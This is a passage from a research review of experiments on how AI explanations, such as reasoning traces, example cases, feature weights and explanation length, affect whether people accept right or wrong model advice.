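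The researchers' figures do not support their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as with two-sided arguments, which the researchers conclude are the only format that helps people tell the two apart. Summaries also slightly increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers conclude that one-sided arguments, too, persuade without informing. This was the only format with which people accepted more wrong answers, but acceptance of right answers rose more.

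The researchers' own main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) when they saw arguments on both sides. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' inability to judge an answer shown alone, but an explanation should remedy that inability.

None of these differences is well established. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so two formats could easily differ by 14 points by chance, and the paper's main results include no significance tests. Showing arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

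The best format also seemed to depend on how familiar people were with the problem. They rated their familiarity before they saw the answer. The table shows how often they judged the answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
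| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Showing arguments on both sides worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem, and worst for people who said they knew the answer. Some of the latter may have abandoned a sound judgement after reading a plausible counter-argument. But few people can have known the answers to problems this hard, so the results for this group are especially unreliable. Among people who could not solve the problem, the reasoning trace led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust than the two-sided format.

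Summaries helped little when people might have solved the problem. With summaries, 44.9% of the answers these people accepted were wrong, the highest share for any format with an explanation. Summaries deserve closer testing because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the full trace.

People again rated the most persuasive format highest. In 83% of cases, they called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the trace in 56.5% of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and were right in 67% of their judgements. People may therefore have taken a confusing trace as a warning, which a polished rewrite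 would remove.

Which format works better also depends on how often the model is wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate model, arguments on both sides would work better than a one-sided argument only if the model was right less than about 64% of the time.

### Reasons and agreement in used-car advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides firmer evidence on one-sided reasons. Its 240 participants, who all had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. They saw photos, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the listings. A random half of the participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

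| | No written reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row was statistically significant, but the fall in the second was not. The effect of written reasons on reliance also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Written reasons raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, to 65%, because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. Always following the advice would have given 75% accuracy.

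The experiment also tested whether seeing how the advice came about would help people. Half of the participants saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photos and one only on the specifications. When these verdicts agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0% versus 70.8% for people who did not see them) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

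The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was not a reason to trust it. Both verdicts also came from the same model and could share its mistakes, but participants seem to have treated them as independent evidence. Unlike these verdicts, the model's failures on similar cases in the 2023 study gave people real evidence about an error.

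Disagreement between the two verdicts might still be a useful warning in a system where it does predict errors. Its designers would probably have to explain this on screen, since participants saw the disagreement without learning what it meant. The written reasons didn't help, because each supported a single verdict and none explained why the two differed.

### Letting people check the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026), people without special expertise judged factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them. They could easily open the evidence behind each verdict, so they had more to check than the model's own account. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether its verdict was right.

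Participants used the evidence in every condition. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible as long as people can recognise bad explanations, but a wrong explanation that reads well could stop them from opening the evidence that would show the error.

Participants also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had deliberately left out the sources' names. Evidence counts as outside information only if it comes from outside and is sound, and readers have trouble judging either when they can't see who wrote it. The findings show what people chose to look at, but they don't show that the evidence led people to reject more wrong verdicts.

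*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this experiment, explains why highlights alone are a weak substitute. In a fact-checking example, the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but highlighting each word separately does not show that the "Rodney" in the claim matches the "Rodney" in the evidence. The thesis also covers highlights that connect pairs of words or longer passages, which a reader could use to find the relevant sentence and check it.

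### Which formats help people discriminate

The explanation most likely to help is a set of similar cases with true labels, including cases the model got wrong. It has the strongest rationale, because the labels contain information the model did not use correctly, and people easily notice a failed prediction. But the direct evidence comes from only 26 people. Traces and two-sided arguments may also help, though a larger trial could overturn either result.

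One-sided reasons, similar examples shown without labels, and matching verdicts from a single model mostly persuade people to accept the model's prediction. They can raise accuracy when the model is better than its users, but telling people that the model is better could do the same. Feature scores are harder to classify because they can show that a prediction is a close call, but people rarely noticed this. A designer would do better to state it in words than to leave it in a chart.

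Labelled examples are practical for a lender or hospital that has thousands of past cases with known outcomes. They are much harder to provide when a user asks a chatbot an open-ended question, because there may be no similar question with a settled answer. In that case, the nearest equivalent is named sources that the user can open.

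## How does the number of examples shown change understanding?

More examples generally help people work out what a model responds to. In a 2020 experiment, people correctly predicted how part of an image network would respond 73% of the time after seeing one photo and 91% after seeing 18. But the network hardly responded to nine of the 18 photos, so the gain did not come from the number of photos alone.

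The gain was also in prediction, since participants in that experiment had no advice to accept or reject. In a follow-up study, people who saw nine examples were only slightly better than people who saw none at working out which part of a photo mattered.

### What one example leaves open

Suppose the hotel-review model calls a review fake whenever it has one particular feature, and a reader wants to know which of four it is: the review names Chicago, mentions a husband, uses the word "perfect" or has fewer than 50 words. The reader sees four reviews in turn, each with the model's label.

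| Review | Chicago | Husband | "Perfect" | Under 50 words | Model's label | Clues still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | fake | all four |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | fake | Chicago, husband, length |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | fake | Chicago, husband, length |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | genuine | Chicago |

The first review fits every guess about which clue the model uses. The second lacks the word "perfect" but the model still labels it fake, so that word can't be the clue. The third has the same features as the second, so it rules out nothing more. The fourth is a counterexample, a review that has some of the suspected clues but gets the other label. It is short and mentions a husband, so neither of those features can be the clue.

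A well-chosen example can rule out half of the remaining clues. If there were 16 clues at first, four such examples would identify the right one, while a hundred copies of the first review would leave all 16. Real models combine many clues and give them different weights, so a few examples never show this exactly what a model relies on. The reader also has to think of the right clue before an example can confirm it.

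People can predict a model's output well and still be wrong about the reason for it. A reader who stops after the third review and settles on "husband" will get every label right as long as the reviews that mention husbands also name Chicago, and can notice the mistake only when a review has one without the other.

### One photo or eighteen

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well examples help people predict the behaviour of single units in a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model widely used for images. A unit is an internal part of the network that responds to some pattern, such as stripes or dogs' faces, and its activation is the strength of that response. The study did not test predictions of the network's final answer.

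In each trial, participants saw example images for one unit. They then chose which of two new photos would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some examples were ordinary photos from a large public collection. Others were synthetic images, made by software that starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Researchers had promoted synthetic images as a precise way to show what a unit detects, and Borowski and colleagues included the photos only as a simple baseline.

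The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs, and 45 units. Each trial with examples showed nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants were right 92% of the time with photos and 82% with synthetic images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photos. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance.

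Some participants said that the weakly activating images had been a crucial clue, because anyone who could tell which of the two new photos activated the unit less could choose the other one. Borowski and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units. Each trial showed either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

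| Correct predictions | One strongly activating image | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 73% | 91% |
| Synthetic images | 64% | 72% |

The 18-point gain for photos is large compared with the margins of error of three to four points either way. But the two columns differ both in the number of images and in whether the trial included weakly activating ones. Borowski and colleagues report that each change tended to improve accuracy by itself, so the number of images probably matters. However, a designer can't use the gain from one photo to 18 to work out how much eight more photos of the same kind would improve accuracy.

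For synthetic images, the gain was only eight points. In the first experiment, which showed synthetic images in the same way as the right-hand column, people were right ten points more often, so the choice of units and participants seems to matter about as much as the number of examples. More examples are of limited use when each one is hard to read, and several participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. Some of the images did not match any concept that people could name.

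Ten of the 23 people in the second experiment were familiar with CNNs and 13 were not. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 44% of the time. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points, but it does show that people can do well at this task without knowing how networks work. The researchers told lay participants that the examples were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which new photo would be another favourite. Answering that question is a matter of visual matching, which a machine-learning course may do little to improve.

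Two features of the design probably raised everyone's scores. Participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and several lay participants said this taught them better strategies. Users of real systems rarely get feedback this quickly. The two new photos also came from opposite extremes of activation, and the weaker one was always among the 20 that activated the unit least in a collection of 50,000. This made the choice much easier than it would be for two ordinary photos. Borowski and colleagues chose these conditions to find out how well people could do at best.

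### What nine photos don't reveal

Extreme test photos also let people succeed with the wrong explanation. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still correctly choose the dog over the teapot. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that distinguishes between these two explanations.

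The researchers took a photo that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Each square was the average colour of the area it covered, and its sides were 40% as long as the photo's. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that would still activate the unit more. To do this reliably, they had to know which part of the photo the unit was responding to.

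The researchers assigned 250 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to five groups of 50. Four groups saw nine strongly activating images:

- photos
- synthetic images
- a mixture of the two
- photos with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit

The fifth group saw no examples and was right 60% of the time. The other four groups were right 66% to 68% of the time and did not differ significantly from one another. A simple rule that used no examples, choosing the copy that left the main object more visible, was right 63% of the time.

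Low effort by the crowd workers does not seem to explain the small gain, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher. People were right more often when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, so some of the difficulty came from the test photos.

The most likely reason is the same as in the hotel case. Photos of dogs nearly always show both eyes and faces, so a ninth photo rules out no more than the third review did. Synthetic images were meant to solve this problem because they could in principle show the eyes without the face, but in this test they were no better than photos. It is more surprising that the blurred photos didn't help more than the others, since they showed which patch was important. The patch may have been too large for people to tell what in it mattered.

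This study always showed nine images or none, so we can't tell from it whether three would work as well as nine. It also left out weakly activating images and gave no feedback after the practice trials. Because several things changed at once, we can't attribute the whole drop in accuracy, from about 90% in the earlier experiments to under 70% here, to the harder question.

A larger study supports both the original finding and the doubts about it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photos with nine image networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers, who always saw 18 examples. Photos again helped more than synthetic images for every network tested with both, and people who saw photos were right about 80% of the time. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose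 less extreme test photos to make the task harder. Even 18 examples gave people only a rough idea of what a unit does, which was enough to tell the extreme photos apart.

Newer and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than the one Borowski and colleagues used, and some were harder. All of these networks predate 2024, and the results are weak evidence of how many examples someone would need to predict a current language model's behavior.

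### Choosing which examples to show

If the third review in the hotel case adds nothing, replacing it can help more than adding a fifth. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) combines prototypes, which are typical cases, with criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent poorly. For fake hotel reviews, the prototypes might be three reviews full of vague praise, and the criticism might be a fake that complains about street noise. A reader who saw only the prototypes might conclude that a complaint proves a review is genuine.

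Three similar fakes don't show how varied fake reviews are or where the category ends. A criticism, such as the noisy fake, shows the variety because it differs from the others but is still fake. A counterexample, such as a genuine review full of vague praise, would show where the category ends.

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) developed software that selects small, varied sets of training examples to explain a single prediction. The software first estimates each example's influence, which is how much better or worse the model would do on this case without that example in its training data. It then sorts the most influential examples into four groups, based on whether they supported the prediction and whether their own label matches it.

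| | Labelled fake | Labelled genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the prediction | Similar fakes | Genuine reviews that look different from this one |
| Opposed the prediction | Fakes that look different from this one | Similar genuine reviews |

Choosing the most influential examples in a group could still produce near-copies. For one spam message, an older method that goes by influence alone returned four spam messages that were nearly the same. AIDE instead looks for the set with the highest total score:

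α × influence + β × similarity to the case + γ × diversity

The first two terms add up over all the examples in the set. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of examples, so four messages with an average similarity of 0.9 have a diversity of 0.1. The designer must choose the weights α, β and γ, which determine how much each quality counts.

In a test without human participants, Nematov and colleagues planted a rule in a set of text messages: most short messages with a question mark counted as spam. AIDE and an older method then chose supporting examples to explain predictions that fitted the rule. The rule held for 88% of AIDE's examples, compared with 52% of the older method's. A reader would therefore have had a better chance of discovering the rule with AIDE from the same number of messages.

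The opposing examples can also expose a flaw in the model. In one case, a model labelled a photo of a fish as a dog. Both the dog photos that supported this label and the fish photos that opposed it had people in them. Comparing these photos with the other fish photos suggested that the model treated people as a sign of a dog. The researchers then looked for other fish photos with people in them and found more that the model had mislabelled.

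There is less evidence that AIDE helps ordinary users. Thirty-three volunteers, from master's students to professors, looked at its explanations for three predictions. Thirty-one agreed that the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction, 26 agreed for a wrong one and 24 for an ambiguous one. All 33 thought the contrast between groups had improved their understanding. But the study did not test prediction or reliance, and the volunteers saw no other method for comparison. In other experiments, people often gave high ratings to explanations that did not help them.

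AIDE also has a weakness for people deciding whether to accept advice, because it chooses which groups of examples to show based on what the user wants to know. For a prediction that seems correct, it shows only examples that supported it. For an ambiguous one, it shows similar cases on both sides, and for a wrong one, all four groups. This suits a developer who already knows the right answer, but a user who wrongly believes a prediction is correct would see nothing that counts against it, when they most need opposing examples. Always showing examples from both sides would be safer for these users.

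### Laying the examples out

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested three layouts for the examples on 33 employees of an American national laboratory. Participants saw a leaf and a model's suggestion for its species, then decided whether to follow the suggestion. They judged 27 leaves under each condition, and the model's suggestion was correct for 20 of them.

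The examples formed a path from the new leaf, through similar leaves in the training data, to leaves of other species. Participants could see what the suggested species looked like and where it began to resemble another. The three layouts were a grid with a column for each species, a tree with the new leaf at the top, and a network of linked leaves. Each example appeared as a photo or a rose chart, a round diagram of the 14 measurements the model used.

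Yang and colleagues call their main outcome appropriate trust, but it measures reliance. It is the share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Every layout of examples improved this share compared with the suggestion alone. With photos, participants nearly always made good decisions. But the control condition showed no labelled leaves beside the suggestion, so an ordinary field guide might have helped almost as much.

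With photos, people made similar decisions whether the layout was a grid, a tree or a network, although they found the grid the most helpful. With rose charts, they made better decisions with the tree or the network than with the grid, but most still preferred the grid. The links between leaves may have helped people compare charts that were hard to read.

Whether people saw photos or charts mattered far more than the layout. The charts were closer to the model's calculation because they showed the 14 measurements it used, but people relied on the model more appropriately with photos. Photos are easier to read, and they let people notice details the model didn't have because the measurements leave them out.

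Participants learned after every decision whether the model had been right. They judged more than 200 leaves from only ten species over two days, so they also had plenty of time to learn the species. People who see each kind of case only once might gain less from the same examples.

### How many examples would help someone decide?

None of these studies both varied the number of examples and measured reliance. Borowski and colleagues varied the number but measured prediction. Yang and colleagues did measure reliance, but every layout showed the same examples. The earlier experiments on wrong advice each used a fixed number of examples, either two or three.

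We can still work out how more examples could help if each one shows whether the model was right. The hotel-review model is 90% accurate on city hotels and 60% on campsites. Suppose a reader is right 70% of the time on both and doesn't know that the model does worse on campsites. The reader sees the model's record on similar reviews and follows the model only if that record is good.

| Similar reviews shown | Follow the model if it was right on | City hotels: follows the model | Campsites: follows the model | Right answers on an even mix |
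|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both | 81% | 36% | 76.3% |
| 5 | at least 4 | 92% | 34% | 77.5% |
| 10 | at least 8 | 93% | 17% | 78.5% |

Always following the model would give 75%, and following it only on city hotels would give 80%. Seeing two examples achieves about a quarter of that possible 5-point gain, and seeing ten achieves about 70%. With two examples, chance often makes a good model look bad or a bad one look good. More examples make it easier to tell them apart, although each one helps less than the one before.

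The calculation depends on which examples the reader sees. If the collection contains only three campsite reviews, seven of the ten nearest reviews will be about city hotels, and the model's good record on those will hide its poor record on campsites. The examples should also come from held-out data, because models usually do better on their training data.

Readers would also have to interpret the model's record on similar cases correctly. In the 2023 study of income and biographies, people usually overruled wrong advice when the model had failed on both similar cases, but seldom reached the right answer when it had failed on only one. A mixed record over ten cases may be just as hard to interpret. A designer could show two or three contrasting cases in full and summarize the rest as a count, such as "right on 6 of the 10 most similar reviews". An experiment could test this by randomly assigning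 people to see two cases, ten cases, or two cases and a count, then comparing the groups' RAIR and RSR.

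## When does more detail make errors harder to catch?

Besides showing more past cases, a designer can tell people more about a model by displaying the calculation behind an answer, listing more of the factors that went into it, or having a language model write three paragraphs instead of a sentence. It seems natural to expect the extra detail to expose the model's mistakes.

More detail sometimes hides errors. In a set of large experiments published in 2021, people who could see how a model priced apartments were worse at correcting a badly wrong price than people who couldn't. Longer answers from language models have made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet in a small study of music recommendations, the people with the fullest explanations understood the system best.

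Detail can do harm in at least three ways, each with a different remedy. It can distract people from a fact that matters (overload), make an answer look better founded than it is (persuasion by length), or lead people to conclusions the explanation doesn't support (over-reading).

### An apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

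The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups, one of which had no model. The other four saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. With one exception near the end, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same price, so differences in behaviour came from what people saw rather than from how good the model was.

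Participants practiced on ten apartments, with feedback on the real price, and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve. The average price in this market was $1.2 million.

| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden |
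|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's price | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Gap between own estimate and the real price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |

The first row shows the results for forward simulation. Two visible weights made people much better at it, but people who saw eight weights did worse than any other group.

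The second row measures reliance as the gap between people's estimates and the model's. A smaller gap is better, because people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Those who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the complex, hidden one, so being able to predict the model did not help them use it. Any version of the model was still better than none, and people without one missed the real price by $331,000.

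The last two apartments were unusual. The stranger one had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit a weakness in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and so priced this apartment far too high. People who saw the model's weights valued it at about $1.43 million on average, roughly $125,000 more than people who didn't. They corrected less of the model's mistake, although the researchers had expected them to correct more.

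The invented apartment has no real price, so this result can't show exactly how wrong anyone was. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. Here too, people who saw the weights were less accurate than those who didn't, and people with a model were less accurate than those without one. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and all prices cut to a tenth produced the same main results.

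### Did people have too much to look at?

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model. Seeing the model's weights then no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw two possible reasons. One was overload. People who had to take in the weights may have overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms, and making their own estimate first would have drawn their attention to it. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's price when they made their final estimate. Those who were shown the weights would have guessed a higher price for the apartment with three bathrooms.

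The fourth experiment separated the two. Its 800 participants did not guess the model's price, so they had no guess to anchor on. All of them used the two-feature model, and a random half saw a message flagging unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows their average estimates for two invented apartments that the model overpriced.

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
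| Three bathrooms in 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Three bathrooms in 726 square feet, message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms in 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| Three bathrooms in 350 square feet, message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected less, as before, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer significant for the second. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the change for the first apartment is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller change for the second could easily be.

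The researchers conclude that the message helped people notice what they had missed because of overload. That may be right, but two weights are not much to read, and adding six more in the earlier experiments had no strong effect on how well people corrected mistakes. Nobody recorded where participants looked or asked whether they had noticed the bathrooms. A message that calls an apartment a possible outlier also gives people a reason to doubt the price, in addition to directing their attention.

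The weights may also have made the price look justified. Someone who sees $350,000 beside "bathrooms" can work out why the model's price is so high and may not ask whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a tiny apartment.

A less likely explanation is that visible weights simply made the model more persuasive, because people who saw them didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments.

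A case-specific warning like this message is worth having whatever the explanation, since it also improved the estimates of people who saw no weights.

### What slows a reader down

Some kinds of detail take much more effort to check than others. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured this with 600 people from Mechanical Turk. The explanations were lists of rules about what an imaginary alien likes to eat or which medicine it needs. For example, a rule might be that the alien wants fruit and grains if it is the weekend and windy. Participants saw the rules, the situation and a recommendation, and checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

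The researchers wrote the rules themselves so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. Their analysis included 452 people who had passed the practice questions. The table shows the average extra time for a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 3.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| One more item in a rule's conclusion | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
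| One more newly defined concept | 8.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

Some explanations defined a new concept that readers needed before they could apply another rule, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster, on average, when the rules instead spelled out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it applied. The researchers had expected definitions to make people faster, since they shorten the rules. A designer who wants to simplify an explanation may therefore do better to cut lines and technical terms than to avoid repetition.

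Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. More lines made people slightly less accurate, while more new concepts seemed to make them slightly more accurate, perhaps because they had to concentrate harder. But the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions. Outside the study, a busy loan officer may skip eight extra lines that take another 30 seconds to read.

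The task also leaves out the most important kind of error, which is a bad rule. Participants checked only whether a recommendation followed from the rules. On the three-bathroom apartment, a person could pass this test by confirming that the model had added up its weights correctly, even if the weights themselves were wrong.

### Where fuller explanations helped

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues found that people can learn a lot from a long explanation. Their 17 participants, none with a computer science background, listened to up to eight songs that a music recommender chose for them and read explanations on paper of why it chose each one.

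The researchers varied how truthfully an explanation described the system (soundness) and how much of the system it described (completeness). The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. A sound explanation showed some of those trees, while an unsound one replaced them with a single rule about one feature of the song. A complete explanation also covered how the parts of the system worked together, how certain the system was, and all 15 listeners whose tastes it had matched to the participant's.

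The researchers scored people on their correct and incorrect statements about how the recommender worked. People who got the soundest and most complete explanations earned three of the top four scores, and only their group correctly described how the system selected songs. Most of those who got a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

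The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the apartment experiments. Kulesza and colleagues tested how well people understood the system and gave them no wrong advice to catch. A researcher also sat with each participant and asked after every song why the system had chosen it, which gave people time and a reason to study the explanation. The apartment participants had to take in the weights while also thinking about bathrooms and floor area. The music study had about four people for each version of the explanation, so its result could also be partly luck.

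The way people receive detail may matter as much as the amount. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested this with 32 people, who read about the training data of a tool that recommends real estate. They saw either a summary or a detailed account, either all at once or in steps, and then assessed the system by writing a critique of it.

People who went through the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and found the task about as demanding as people with summaries did. People who got the same detail all at once did not consistently do better than those with summaries. This is some of the more direct evidence for overload, because the two groups given the detailed account differed only in how they received it. But each group had only about eight people, if the groups were equal in size, so the study needs repeating on a larger scale. People preferred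 the summaries, even though these did not lead to better critiques.

Detail that people accept without studying may be more dangerous. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, which found that overly detailed explanations from a medical advice system increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

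### Reading more into an explanation than it states

An explanation can be true, short and easy to understand, and still leave people with a false belief. Suppose a chart shows that length is the most important feature in the hotel-review model. A reader may conclude that the model is more likely to classify long reviews as genuine, but the chart shows only how much length matters, not whether greater length makes that classification more or less likely.

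Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of mistake with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four types of explanation for a model that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed when two features varied
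- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction (a counterfactual explanation)
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them as true or false, so the correct answer to the other was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart could not show whether raising someone's insulin level would increase their predicted risk.

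| | Right about what the explanation stated | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the statistical model that Xuan and colleagues fitted to their results. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For three of the four types, people did worse than that on what the explanation left open, which means they were drawn to a definite answer and not just unsure.

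A reader's confidence is a poor sign that they have understood an explanation's limits. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who were right felt more confident than people who were wrong. When it didn't, people who were wrong tended to feel more confident, and this difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself.

The researchers conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. Participants scored lowest at recognising what the two easiest types left open, but the study compared only four types, each with its own questions. There was no such trade-off across participants, as those who understood the stated information well were no worse at recognising what was missing. Some participants may also have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer" because it can feel like giving up. On average, participants chose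 it fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

People with more education scored slightly better on both kinds of statement. A technical background helped people understand what an explanation stated, but had no significant effect on whether they noticed what it left out. Reported knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference either, although only seven of the 200 people claimed even moderate knowledge.

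Reading too much into an explanation could easily lead people to accept wrong advice, but the study does not show this because it measured understanding. For example, a patient who believes that the bar chart shows the effect of insulin might make a treatment decision that the model's output does not support.

One remedy is to pair explanations so that each supplies what the other lacks, as Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025). For the hotel model, a second chart could show whether length counts towards "genuine" or "fake". This would answer one likely question but give people more to read.

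### Longer answers and more confidence

The amount of detail in a language model's explanation depends partly on its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how such explanations affect readers' confidence. They ran two experiments with 301 people in total, all in the United States. Participants saw answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o (all now old models) gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

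The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, which participants did not see, scored 75% to 78% on the same measure. It therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that did not reach the reader.

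In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Each length came in three versions, with the confidence level given as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure".

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and most confident when the explanations were long. But their discrimination, or how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if length didn't affect discrimination as if it did, which is moderate evidence that the extra text didn't help.

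In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) takes this to mean that readers treat length as a sign of expertise. That is plausible, but the longer explanations also contained more reasons, and people may have been responding to those. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the reasons, so the extra content was unlikely to help them.

Detail that doesn't come from the model's own prose can have the same effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with retrieved passages were more confident in both their correct and incorrect judgments than people who had only a model's explanation. The compulsory videos in the 2020 picture experiment also increased agreement with the model, though the increase was significant in only one of the two tasks.

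The model's stated confidence did change people's judgement. In the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across all the exam questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Even when a good warning leads people to doubt an answer, they still need some knowledge of the subject to find a better one.

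### How to tell the three problems apart

Someone who accepts the price of the three-bathroom apartment may have overlooked the number of bathrooms, trusted a detailed account because it was detailed, or assumed that the formula works for apartments of any shape. All three mistakes lead to the same estimate, so researchers who record only estimates can't tell which one occurred.

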